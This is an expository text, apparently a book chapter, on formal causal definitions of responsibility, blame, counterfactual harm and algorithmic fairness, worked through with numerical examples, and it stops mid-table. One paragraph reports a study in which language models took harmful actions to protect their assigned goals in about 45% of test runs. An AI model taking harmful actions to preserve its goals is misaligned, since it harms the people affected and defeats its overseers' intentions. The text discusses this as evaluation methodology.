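Suzy threw and the bottle shattered, so her throw meets the first condition. It meets the second because, if Suzy had not thrown and "Billy hits" were held at its actual value of no, neither rock would have hit the bottle and it would not have shattered. Her throw also meets the third condition, since it is a single event with no part that could be left out, so it is an actual cause.

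Billy's throw fails the second condition. If he does not throw, Suzy's rock still hits the bottle, whichever other variables are held at their actual values.

This verdict depends on more than the bottle's potential outcomes. Experimenters could test every combination of throws and would find that the bottle shatters whenever at least one child throws, a result that is symmetrical between Suzy and Billy. In a model with only the two throws and the bottle, Halpern's definition counts the two throws together as a cause, but neither throw by itself. To single out Suzy, we need to know how the throws led to the shattering and whose rock hit the bottle on this occasion. Similarly, if two AI agents sent the same destructive command to a database, we would need to know whose command the database carried out, which a log could record.

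Halpern also applies the definition to liability, using a case in which company A dumps 100 kg of a pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60 kg, and the fish die.

| Amount that kills the fish | If A had dumped nothing | If B had dumped nothing | Actual cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | fish live | fish live | Each company |
| 80 kg | fish live | fish die | Company A only |
| 50 kg | fish die | fish die | The two together, neither alone |

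Halpern acknowledges that in the middle case the law would typically count company B as a contributor too. The two earlier versions of the definition sometimes do so, because they also allow the other variables to take values they did not actually have. Under those versions, B is a cause if A could have dumped, say, 50 kg.

Other cases are clearer counterexamples to the definition. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. The victim survives. The definition counts the antidote as a cause of survival, because the victim dies if we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote. But without the antidote there would have been no poison. Halpern avoids this result by excluding scenarios that are less normal than what happened, such as one in which the assassin adds the poison anyway. Whether something is a cause then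 depends partly on a judgement about what is normal. He also says he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition of actual cause is the right one.

### Degrees of responsibility

An event either is or isn't an actual cause of an outcome, but responsibility often seems to come in degrees. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern define a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change for the outcome to depend on that cause. An event that was not a cause has degree 0.

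Suppose eleven AI models vote on whether to approve a loan and the majority wins. If all eleven vote yes, any one model's vote would become decisive only if five of the other models switched to no.

| Vote | Other votes that must change | Responsibility of each yes vote | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 | 11/6 |
| 8–3 | 2 | 1/3 | 8/3 |
| 6–5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

The totals are more than 1, so these numbers are not shares of a whole. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that they do not behave like probabilities either. A court would need a further rule to divide damages among the models' owners.

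Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, cites evidence that the measure qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility. But the exact numbers can depend on which imagined scenarios the modeller allows. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy a degree of 1/2 because one change, Billy not throwing, makes her throw decisive. If we also allow a scenario in which Billy throws but his rock doesn't hit the bottle, Suzy's degree rises to 1, because his rock did not in fact hit it and so nothing has to change from what happened. Whether to allow this scenario depends on whether we are willing to imagine a perfect thrower missing.

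Anyone can calculate the degree of responsibility in the voting models from the recorded votes and the majority rule. The majority rule is an equation we know because somebody wrote it, but nobody has such an equation for whether Ruth defaults.

Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is a person's expected degree of responsibility given the probabilities the person assigned (or should have assigned) to the possible situations before acting. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

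Calculating this kind of blame still requires the joint distribution. In a model of the lender's trial with no other variables, the system has responsibility 1 for the default of each borrower it ruins and 0 for everyone else. The lender's degree of blame for giving someone the system is therefore the share of borrowers it ruins, which could be anywhere from 10% to 30%.

### Blame for raising a risk

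Another definition of blame avoids the problem. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, compare how probable the bad outcome was under each action the agent could have taken. For an action a and an alternative b, they calculate

δ(a, b) = P(bad outcome given do(a)) − P(bad outcome given do(b)),

and replace the result with zero if it is negative. Each probability concerns one action, so only the separate distributions matter. For the lender, δ is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 in both of the extreme populations, even though the probability of necessity is 1/3 in one and 1 in the other.

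The full formula reduces blame when the alternative would have been costly:

blameworthiness of a relative to b = δ(a, b) × (N − extra cost of b) / N

The extra cost is zero if b costs no more than a. N is larger than the cost of any action, and a larger N gives cost less weight. If withholding the system would have cost the lender 40 units more than providing it, and N is 100, its blameworthiness falls from 0.10 to 0.06. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a man who could have saved someone only by giving up his life. His inaction raised the probability of the death from 0 to 1, but the cost of the alternative can bring his blameworthiness close to zero.

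The overall degree of blameworthiness is the largest of the values calculated for each alternative. Each value is already an average over everyone, so finding the largest doesn't require the joint distribution of one person's potential outcomes.

The cost term can still require counterfactual knowledge. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define an action's cost by taking the situation as it would otherwise have been and changing only certain variables, such as effort or danger, to the values they would have under that action. This combines two scenarios for the same case, so the expected cost may depend on their joint distribution. Blameworthiness needs only interventional knowledge if the alternative costs no more than the chosen action, because the formula then reduces to δ. The same is true if the cost is simply subtracted from the rest of the utility and has no further effects, because the average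 cost of each action is then enough.

The probabilities describe the situation before the action, and they need not be the agent's own. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warnings about heart patients. They would judge him by the probabilities he would have held if he had read the warnings. Similarly, a lender that ignored its own trial could be judged by the trial's results.

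The measure is forward-looking, so it is the same for a borrower who defaulted and one who repaid. It can support the charge that the lender took an unjustified risk but can't establish that the risk led to Ruth's default.

It can also assign each agent little blame when many cause a loss together. If every fisherman in a fleet justifiably expects the others to overfish, his own restraint would hardly change the chance that the stock collapses, so his blameworthiness is low. The fleet as a whole could have prevented the collapse, so its blameworthiness is close to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open how to divide the group's blame among its members.

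### Dividing errors between a doctor and an AI system

*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) builds on this definition to divide responsibility between people and AI systems. In its main case study, an AI model checks a chest X-ray for pneumonia. The model's diagnosis is final if its confidence is high; otherwise, the image goes to a doctor, who makes the final diagnosis.

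For each error, they consider whether the doctor would also have made it if the doctor had decided every case. If so, they call the error inevitable, and otherwise avoidable. They ran the study on 5,863 labelled X-rays, with a simple neural network as the AI model and a stronger one, ResNet-18, standing in for the doctor.

| Kind of error | Number | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable | 73 | The AI and whoever designed the referral rule |
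| Inevitable, not referred | 83 | The AI and whoever designed the referral rule |
| Inevitable, referred | 2 | The doctor |

The AI and the designer of the referral rule are thus responsible for 156 of the 158 errors. In 83 of those cases, the doctor would have made the same mistake if the AI had referred the case. Qi and colleagues still hold the AI responsible, on the standard that an AI should always consider whether asking for help could reduce the risk of error. They need this standard for more than half of the errors they attribute to the AI, because its failure to refer those cases does not pass a but-for test.

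The split between 73 and 83 depends on an assumed equation that gives the doctor's diagnosis for each image. The study uses ResNet-18 as this equation. A trained network like this normally gives the same answer for the same image, so the researchers could run it to find out what the "doctor" would have said.

A doctor might read the same X-ray differently when tired or after seeing the AI's opinion. Doctors could still examine the 156 images that the AI misjudged and did not refer, and their success rate would estimate how many of those errors were avoidable. If their answers varied from one reading to the next, the rate would not show which errors were avoidable.

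Qi and colleagues also report the F1 score, an overall measure that doesn't need this equation. It combines the share of pneumonia diagnoses that are correct with the share of pneumonia cases found, and it was 0.896 when the "doctor" decided alone and 0.831 when the AI made the confident decisions. They treat the drop as the blameworthiness of introducing the AI, although they define blameworthiness as a difference in the probability of error, and an F1 score is not a probability. Their other case study, in which GPT-4 replaced one of two human essay graders, departs further from the definition. They subtract the system's agreement with the reference grades, 0.478, from 1 and report a blameworthiness of 0.522. This compares the system with perfect agreement, which was not an available alternative.

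## Harm compared with what would otherwise have happened

The most widely accepted philosophical definition of harm, the counterfactual comparative account, resembles the but-for test. Under this account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it, and benefits her if she would have been worse off. The lender's system therefore harmed Ruth if she would have repaid without it. The amount of harm is how much better off she would have been.

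Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this account into a formula that an AI system could use. The harm that an action a caused a person is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y(a₀) = y* given a, x, y) × max{0, U(a₀, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)},

where the sum runs over every outcome y* that might have occurred instead. The terms are as follows:

- y is the outcome that followed, and x is whatever else we know about the person that the action could not affect.
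- a₀ is the default action, the alternative with which we compare a.
- U is the person's utility, a number for how good a result is by her own preferences.
- P(Y(a₀) = y* given a, x, y) is the probability that the default would have led to y* for this person, given what actually happened to her.
- The maximum replaces a negative difference with zero, so that only losses count. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped.

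Nobody knows y before the action, so the expected harm is the average of h over the possible outcomes. If utility is 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one, and the action is assigned at random, the expected harm is P(Y(a₀) = 1, Y(a) = 0). For the study assistant, with "no assistant" as the default, this is the share of people the assistant hurts.

A trial can't determine the expected harm because the formula includes a maximum. A person who gains counts as zero and can't offset a person who loses, so the expected harm depends on the joint distribution. Without the maximum, the expected harm would be the average effect with its sign reversed, which is −0.1 for the study assistant under both model A and model B.

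### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens and colleagues illustrate the formula with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% survive (60% + 20%). Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rates are the same, but Richens and colleagues say doctors favour treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it.

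The paper calculates the harm using a structural causal model in which three independent traits determine whether each patient survives. Half of patients are robust and survive if untreated. Treatment 1 doesn't work on the 40% of patients who are resistant to it, and treatment 2 kills the 20% of patients who are allergic to it.

A patient dies after treatment 1 only if she is resistant and not robust, which is true of 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of patients. None of them would have survived untreated, so the expected harm is 0. A patient dies after treatment 2 if she is allergic. Half of allergic patients are robust and would have survived untreated, so the expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

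A trial of both treatments and a placebo would give only the survival rates, which are 80%, 80% and 50%. Those rates are consistent with any expected harm from 0 to 0.2 for either treatment. We get 0 for treatment 1 because we are told that it has no effect when it fails, and 0.1 for treatment 2 because we assume that allergy and robustness are unrelated. Treatment 2's expected harm would be 0.2 if only robust patients had the allergy, and 0 if none of them had it.

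### Benefit minus harm

Although trials can't determine the expected harm, they can determine the expected benefit minus the expected harm, just as the exam trial determined the share helped minus the share hurt. For any two numbers u and v,

max{0, u − v} − max{0, v − u} = u − v,

because one of the two maxima is always zero. Let u be a person's utility under the action and v her utility under the default. The first term is then her benefit and the second is her harm. Averaging over everyone gives

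expected benefit − expected harm = expected utility of a − expected utility of a₀.

The right-hand side is interventional, but each term on the left needs the joint distribution. Treatment 1 has an expected benefit of 0.3 and an expected harm of 0. Treatment 2 has an expected benefit of 0.4, because it saves the 40% of patients who are neither robust nor allergic, and an expected harm of 0.1. Expected benefit minus expected harm is 0.3 for both treatments, the rise in survival from 50% to 80%.

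It follows that a system that maximises expected utility will accept any increase in harm that comes with an equal increase in benefit. Richens and colleagues propose that it should instead maximise

expected utility − λ × expected harm,

where λ is a number that expresses how averse to harm the system should be. Treatment 1 then scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so any positive λ favours treatment 1. If treatment 2 were the only one available, it would still beat no treatment, which scores 0.5, unless λ were above 3.

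Aversion to harm is different from aversion to risk. In another of their examples, Alice invests $80 with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that adds exactly $10 to whatever she would have received. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade. It rescales her investment if the penalty is small and cancels it if the penalty is larger. An assistant that penalises harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, makes the trade once the penalty weight λ is above about 12, because Alice ends up better off whatever the market does. The assistant can work this out because the same market movement determines her return under every option, much as the same coin toss determined the outcome of both calls in the coin-toss example.

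### Choosing the default action

The amount of harm depends heavily on the default. We can use the same three traits to calculate the expected harm of each option against each possible default.

| Default action | Harm of no treatment | Harm of treatment 1 | Harm of treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 |

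Richens and colleagues regard the default as part of the question and offer no general rule for choosing a row. A claim about a drug's effect is similarly incomplete until we know whether the drug was compared with a placebo or another drug. When clinical guidelines require treatment 1, that is the natural default, and a doctor who gives nothing causes an expected harm of 0.30. For a passer-by with no duty of care, the natural default is no treatment, so the harm from giving nothing is 0. The passer-by failed to benefit the patient, which may also be wrong but is not harm in this sense.

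Any action causes zero harm when compared with itself, so people who can choose the default for comparison after the fact can make their own conduct look harmless. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes a way to price AI agents' actions, addresses this with a contract that names a "safe default" in advance for each action an agent might intend. The safe default is the available action that serves the same intent while committing the agent to the least in the outside world. The operator can't pick a different default after seeing the price.

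*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines harm without a fixed default. It compares any two actions and counts a person as harmed if the one that does better on average gives her a worse result than the other would have.

### Objectives that use only realised outcomes

Machine-learning systems usually maximise the average of some score J(a, x, y), which depends on the action, the circumstances and the outcome. Richens and colleagues call such objectives factual. They prove that building harm aversion into J, for example by penalising deaths after treatment 2 more than deaths after treatment 1, can't work in every environment.

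They call an action strictly harmful if its harm is needless, meaning that another action has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm. The theorem applies if, in some situation, there is a default and two other actions, and no action's worst outcome is at least as good for the person as another action's best. If one action were always at least as good, nobody would need to learn from outcomes. When the condition holds, for every factual objective there is some change in how outcomes depend on actions after which the objective allows strictly harmful choices, even if the system is retrained after the change.

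To see why, suppose that the two treatments swap mechanisms in a second population, so that treatment 1 kills allergic patients and treatment 2 sometimes has no effect. Survival is still 80% with either treatment, so every factual objective gives each treatment the same score as before. An objective that favours treatment 1 therefore causes needless harm in the second population, and one that favours treatment 2 causes it in the first. An objective that scores them equally allows the harmful choice in both.

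The general proof constructs such pairs of populations for any utility function that meets the condition. It starts with three actions that have equal expected utility and whose potential outcomes are independent of each other. It then moves people between combinations of potential outcomes, as in the change from model A to model B, so that one action becomes more or less harmful while the outcome distribution for each action stays the same.

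The theorem proves that a bad shift exists, but not that one is likely, and it sets no minimum on the amount of needless harm. The proof also restricts the system to choosing between actions other than the pure default. An objective that rewards only the default action is also factual, and it never leads to strictly harmful choices because the default's harm is zero in every population, but a system with that objective would never take any other action.

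A more serious limitation is that the proposed remedy, maximising expected utility minus λ times expected harm, requires the structural causal model. Richens and colleagues prove that this never leads to strictly harmful choices in any environment. But the two populations in the example produce identical trial data, so a system that learned only from those data could not tell which treatment was harmful, whatever its objective. Richens and colleagues suggest using an upper bound on the harm when the model is unknown, but in this example the bound is 0.2 for both treatments.

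It is also hard to tell from outside what an AI system "believes" about harm. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) apply the harm formula to a system's own model of the world instead of the true one. They assume that the system acts as if it had such a model and chooses whatever the model predicts will give the highest utility. Even if the system predicts the effects of each decision correctly, its behaviour doesn't reveal how much harm it expects to cause. Two internal models could predict the same effects for every decision, and so lead to the same choices, but give different numbers of people whom a decision would leave worse off.

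### Choosing a drug dose

Richens and colleagues also applied their method to a published model, fitted to several randomised trials, of how the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole reduces symptoms. They measured harm relative to a dose of zero. The dose with the largest average effect was 19.3 mg a day, but somewhat lower doses worked nearly as well with much less expected harm.

| Loss of average effect | Reduction in expected harm |
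|---|---|
| 0.2% | 50% |
| 2% | 90% |

With λ = 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg.

The percentages make the harm sound larger than it is. By the paper's formula and parameters, the expected harm at 19.3 mg is about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, while the average improvement is about 10 points. The calculation counts as harm only symptoms that are worse than they would have been without the drug, so it leaves out side effects.

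The figures depend on an assumption that the trials could not test. In the model, a patient's improvement is

(θ₁ × dose) + (θ₂ × a curved function of the dose) + noise,

where θ₁ and θ₂ vary at random. The calculation assumes that the noise term would have been the same for a given patient at every dose, so it cancels when we compare her actual dose with zero. Such an assumption about how the actual and imagined cases share their randomness is called a coupling. If the noise were instead drawn afresh for each dose, some patients would do worse on the drug simply because they had worse luck, and the expected harm would be higher. The distribution of results at each dose would be the same under either assumption.

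### Harm as an actual cause of a bad outcome

The comparative account has trouble when a second threat is waiting. The drone in the previous section killed refugees who would have died anyway, so on this account it didn't harm them. Beckers and colleagues therefore base their definition on actual causes, which they identify by changing the action while holding chosen other variables at their actual values. An action harms a person if

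1. her utility is below a default level, and
2. the action, rather than some alternative, was an actual cause of this outcome rather than a better one.

They call it strict harm if, in addition, the alternative would not really have left her worse off, once nothing is held fixed.

Beckers and colleagues use a default level of utility, whereas Richens and colleagues use a default action. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a diner who leaves no tip. In the United States, where waiters expect tips and depend on them, the default level plausibly includes a tip, so the diner harms the waiter. In a country where waiters don't expect tips, the diner only fails to benefit the waiter.

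In their main example, an autonomous car detects a stationary car ahead on a highway. It could alert its driver, Bob, but the manufacturer assumes that drivers need ten seconds to react, and the crash is eight seconds away. The car steers into the safety fence and Bob is injured. If it had done nothing, it would have hit the stationary car and injured him much more severely.

Suppose Bob's utility is 1 if he is uninjured, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the stationary car. On the comparative account, with "do nothing" as the default action, swerving into the fence does not harm Bob, since 0.5 is better than 0. Beckers and colleagues take the default utility to be 1, which is higher than Bob's 0.5, so their first condition for harm holds. To test the second, they hold "hits the stationary car" at its actual value of no and remove the swerve. Bob would then hit nothing and be uninjured,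 so the swerve harmed him. But it was not strict harm, because without the swerve, and with nothing held fixed, he would have hit the stationary car.

Bob replies that if the car had alerted him, he could have steered around the obstacle. If he is right and we add "alert Bob" to the car's options, the swerve becomes strict harm. Richens and colleagues' formula also gives a harm of 0.5 if alerting Bob is the default action. Either way, the dispute is about which alternatives the manufacturer should have allowed and what Bob would have done.

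### What each side says against the other

In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern extend their definition to measure the amount of harm. If the action was an actual cause of the outcome, the amount of harm is the utility of the better outcome or the default level, whichever is lower, minus the actual utility. If there are several alternatives, they use the largest result. They apply this measure to the two treatments, with being cured as the default level, and get different figures from Richens and colleagues.

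| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues, compared with no treatment | 0% | 10% |
| Beckers and colleagues | 16% | 20% |

Treatment 2 kills patients before the disease can, so it is an actual cause of death for all of the 20% of patients who die after receiving it. Treatment 1 also leaves 20% of patients dead, and four in five of them, or 16% of all patients given treatment 1, would have survived with treatment 2.

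Richens and colleagues object that treatment 1 leaves nobody worse off than no treatment. They would say it benefits some patients less than treatment 2 does, not that it harms them. Beckers and colleagues reply that if "no treatment" is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, which would make doing nothing preferable to treatment 2. This is a good objection to minimising harm alone, but it is weaker against the rule Richens and colleagues propose, under which treatment 2 beats doing nothing unless λ is above 3.

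Beckers and colleagues also describe a doctor who prescribes the standard medication and whose patient has a rare allergic reaction that is far worse than the original illness. The doctor clearly harmed the patient, but if the standard medication is the default action, the comparative formula gives zero harm. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is a point of comparison, not a judgement about what the doctor ought to have done. To find out whether the medication was harmful, we should compare giving it with giving no medication.

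When a second threat would have caused the same loss, Richens and colleagues measure harm along chosen causal paths. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have stolen them. The total harm is zero, because Bob would have lost the clubs anyway. The direct harm is the loss of the clubs, because it is calculated with Eve behaving as she actually did, which was not to steal them. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller too much freedom, because the definition doesn't determine which paths to include.

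Richens and colleagues think the freedom is necessary. They compare a thief who steals $1 from Bob, and so prevents a better thief from stealing $2, with a sniper who shoots Bob painlessly to save him from being tortured to death. Many people would say the thief harmed Bob and the sniper did not. But the two cases have the same causal equations, so no formula that uses only the equations and utilities can produce both judgments.

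They also give counterexamples to the rival definition. In one, a soldier is drowning, and his officer decides not to swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter would have shot the soldier if the officer had attempted a rescue, and another shoots him because the officer doesn't. If we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter didn't shoot and imagine a rescue, the soldier lives. The rival definition therefore counts the officer's decision as harm, even though the soldier would have died either way.

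The default level causes a different problem. Alice steals money from Bob, and Eve takes pity on him and gives him the same amount. If the default level is what Bob had at the start, he is not below it, so by this definition the theft didn't harm him.

Both definitions need counterfactual knowledge. The comparative formula needs the joint distribution of outcomes under the action and the default. The rival definition may need the outcomes of every alternative and the process that led to the result, such as whether the allergy or the disease killed the patient. The rival definition is also much harder to compute. Richens and colleagues point out that it can't be applied directly to their dose model, where the possible doses and outcomes form a continuous range.

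### Definitions of harm that trials can settle

A weaker definition counts a treatment as harmful if a group's average utility is lower with it than with the existing standard of care, and considers only that average. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) calls this interventionist harm. A trial can show whether a treatment is harmful in this sense. By this definition the lender's system is harmful, and the study assistant is not, even in model B.

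Sawant and Stensrud argue that counting the people a treatment leaves worse off can produce inconsistent rankings. In their hypothetical example, doctors choose between three ways of managing latent tuberculosis. The numbers in brackets rank the results from 1 (worst) to 6 (best).

| Option | Results | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) | 3.5 |
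| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2), 1/2 are cured with side effects (5) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3), 1/6 are cured without side effects (6) | 3.5 |

At least half of patients would do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half would do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. A clinic that switches whenever at least as many patients gain as lose would therefore end up prescribing weak antibiotics. But at least two-thirds of patients would do worse with weak antibiotics than with no treatment.

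Sawant and Stensrud acknowledge that the problem comes from counting people without considering how much each gains or loses. The formula of Richens and colleagues includes these amounts. If we use the ranks as utilities, the averages are equal, so the benefit-harm identity implies that expected benefit equals expected harm in all three comparisons. The three options therefore tie instead of forming a circle.

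Other definitions don't compare outcomes. On the philosopher Elizabeth Harman's account, to harm someone is to cause a state that is bad in itself, such as pain, disease or death. A trial can show how often such states follow an action, but determining whether the action caused one in a particular person raises the same difficulty as Ruth's case. These definitions also miss some losses. Richens and colleagues point out that someone who steals half of your lottery winnings has arguably harmed you, even though being left with the other half isn't bad in itself. Similarly, an evaluator who counted only deaths would see no difference between treatments 1 and 2.

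Tests of language models can likewise count harmful actions without comparing them with a default. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) reports the share of all test runs in which a model takes a harmful action. In one environment, 76.8% of runs ended in either a harmful action or a refusal, and 59.0% of those were harmful, so the overall rate was 45.3%. Evaluators can measure this rate by running the model many times. To measure how many harmful actions the model adds, they would also need the rate for the person or system that would otherwise do the job, but comparing the two rates is still an interventional comparison.

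## Fairness definitions at all three levels

Researchers have proposed definitions of fairness at all three levels of the causal hierarchy. These definitions usually compare two values of a protected attribute, such as sex or race, whereas definitions of harm compare two actions towards the same person.

Let A be the protected attribute (1 for a woman, 0 for a man) and D the decision about a person (1 for a yes, such as a job offer). Y is what the decision-maker wants to predict, such as whether the person would do the job well, and X is everything else on record about the person. D(1) and D(0) are the decisions the same person would get as a woman and as a man. A decision rule satisfies a definition in the table if its equation holds.

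| Level | Definition | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | Demographic parity | P(D = 1 given A = 1) = P(D = 1 given A = 0) |
| Observational | Equalised odds | P(D = 1 given A = 1, Y = y) = P(D = 1 given A = 0, Y = y), for each y |
| Interventional | No total effect | P(D(1) = 1) = P(D(0) = 1) |
| Interventional | Interventional fairness | P(D = 1 given do(A = 1, E = e)) = P(D = 1 given do(A = 0, E = e)), for each e |
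| Counterfactual | Counterfactual fairness | P(D(1) = 1 given A = a, X = x) = P(D(0) = 1 given A = a, X = x), for each a and x |
| Counterfactual | No natural direct effect | P(D(1, Z(0)) = 1) = P(D(0) = 1) |
| Counterfactual | No natural indirect effect | P(D(0, Z(1)) = 1) = P(D(0) = 1) |
| Counterfactual | No effect along unfair paths | P(D(1, R(1), E(0)) = 1) = P(D(0) = 1) |

In the last three rows, Z stands for the variables through which the attribute affects the decision indirectly. In the hiring example below, these are a hobby (R) and a degree (E). D(1, Z(0)) is the decision a person would get as a woman with the hobby and degree she would have had as a man.

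### Equal rates in the records

Records are enough to check the first two definitions. A dispute about COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, centred on definitions of this kind. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) recount in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* that the news organisation ProPublica found unequal error rates in 2016. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had high-risk scores. Among those who did reoffend, 48% of white defendants and 28% of Black defendants had low-risk scores.

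This violates equalised odds. The company that made COMPAS replied that its scores were calibrated, meaning that people with the same score reoffended at the same rate whatever their race. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) explains that a score cannot meet both standards except in special cases, such as perfect prediction. Anyone with the records could check whether the scores met each standard, but could not determine from the records which standard mattered.

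Equal rates can also hide an effect. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, imagine software that decides which teachers a school system should fire. The question is whether it is biased against teachers who start the year with a weak class. Half of the schools are in low-income areas and half in high-income areas, and the software fires these shares of teachers:

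| Class at the start of the year | Low-income area | High-income area |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1% | 25% |
| Strong | 2% | 6.75% |

In the records, 80% of weak classes are in low-income areas, so the share of teachers with weak classes who lose their jobs is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 25% = 5.8%. For teachers with strong classes, 80% of whom work in high-income areas, the share is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 6.75% = 5.8%, so demographic parity holds. But if every teacher had a weak class, 13% would lose their jobs, compared with 4.4% if every teacher had a strong class. The total effect of a weak class is therefore 8.6 percentage points.

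A school system could confirm this by assigning classes at random, but nobody can assign an applicant's sex at random, as Makhlouf and colleagues point out. Evaluators therefore have to estimate the total effect of sex from records and an assumption about common causes. If nothing affects both the attribute and the decision, the total effect equals the gap in the records. In *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), Kusner, Loftus and colleagues expect demographic attributes to have no such common causes.

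Interventional fairness allows some of the attribute's effects. *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a construction company that hires strong applicants. Sex affects strength, but strength is a legitimate criterion (an "admissible attribute"). The definition therefore compares men and women after setting their strength to the same value. Like the total effect, it uses only the separate distribution of decisions under each intervention.

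### Two models of a test score

Kusner and colleagues count a decision as fair to a person if she would also have received it had she belonged to the other group. Their equation conditions on her actual characteristics, X, which may include consequences of the group attribute, A, such as a test score. In that case, the equation combines her actual score with the decision she would have received after a change that might have altered that score. This makes it counterfactual, although it looks interventional because each side contains only one potential outcome. If A and X fully determine the decision, the equation holds only if D(1) = D(0) for practically everyone.

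Suppose an employer tests all applicants and makes an offer to everyone who passes. In the "coin" model, a fair coin toss determines each person's result, regardless of group. In the "flip" model, the toss determines results in the same way for people in group 0, but the result is reversed for people in group 1.

| Kind of applicant | Result in group 0 | Result in group 1 | Coin model | Flip model |
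|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes either way | pass | pass | 50% | 0% |
| Passes only in group 0 | pass | fail | 0% | 50% |
| Passes only in group 1 | fail | pass | 0% | 50% |
| Fails either way | fail | fail | 50% | 0% |

In both models, half of each group passes, in the records and in any experiment that set people's group, so demographic parity holds and the total effect is zero. In the coin model, the offers are counterfactually fair to everyone. In the flip model, everyone would have had the opposite result in the other group, so the offers are counterfactually unfair to everyone. Mixtures of the two models fit the same data, so the share of people the employer treats unfairly could be anything from 0% to 100%.

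Loftus and colleagues therefore think that fairness to individuals, as opposed to fairness averaged over groups, requires the joint distribution of potential outcomes.

The employer can still guarantee counterfactual fairness without knowing which model is true. Kusner and colleagues prove that a decision is counterfactually fair if it depends only on things that the protected attribute does not affect. A lottery would qualify, but the test would qualify only if the employer knew that group had no effect on anyone's result. To use this guarantee, the employer must know what the attribute affects, but not how it affects each person. It may also have to ignore most of what it knows about applicants.

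To keep more of that information, Kusner and colleagues estimate the background noise and base decisions on it. In one of their examples, a car insurer knows who drives a red car. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that ignores race and charges more for red cars overcharges that group. Suppose instead that

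preference for red = effect of race + aggressiveness.

An insurer that knows a customer's race can subtract its effect on the preference and charge for aggressiveness alone, so the insurer that uses race is the fair one. This works because the assumed equation gives race the same effect on every member of the group. Data on averages could not rule out that race strengthens the preference in some people and weakens it in others.

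### Fair and unfair routes to a job offer

Counterfactual fairness treats every effect of the attribute as unfair, which many people would find too strict. In 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44.3% of the men who applied for graduate study and 34.6% of the women. Individual departments admitted men and women at about the same rates, but more women had applied to the most selective ones. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, regard an effect of sex through choice of department as fair. Loftus and colleagues are less sure, because socialisation may have steered women towards crowded and badly funded fields. Data cannot settle which routes are unfair, but once someone has decided, path-specific effects measure how much of the attribute's effect passes along those routes.

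Makhlouf and colleagues use a hiring example in which sex affects the decision by three routes:

Sex → Decision

Sex → Hobby → Decision

Sex → Degree → Decision

They treat the route through the degree as fair, but the route through the hobby as unfair because a mechanical hobby mainly indicates that the applicant is a man.

In an invented example for this graph, an applicant's chance of an offer is 20%, plus 40 percentage points for a degree, plus 20 points for a mechanical hobby, minus 10 points for being a woman. Half of men and 60% of women have degrees, while 60% of men and 20% of women have mechanical hobbies. We start with the offer rate if everyone were a man, then change sex from male to female along one route at a time.

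| Direct route | Hobby | Degree | Offer rate | Change from first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a man | As a man | As a man | 20 + 12 + 20 = 52% | |
| As a woman | As a man | As a man | 10 + 12 + 20 = 42% | −10 |
| As a woman | As a woman | As a man | 10 + 4 + 20 = 34% | −18 |
| As a woman | As a woman | As a woman | 10 + 4 + 24 = 38% | −14 |

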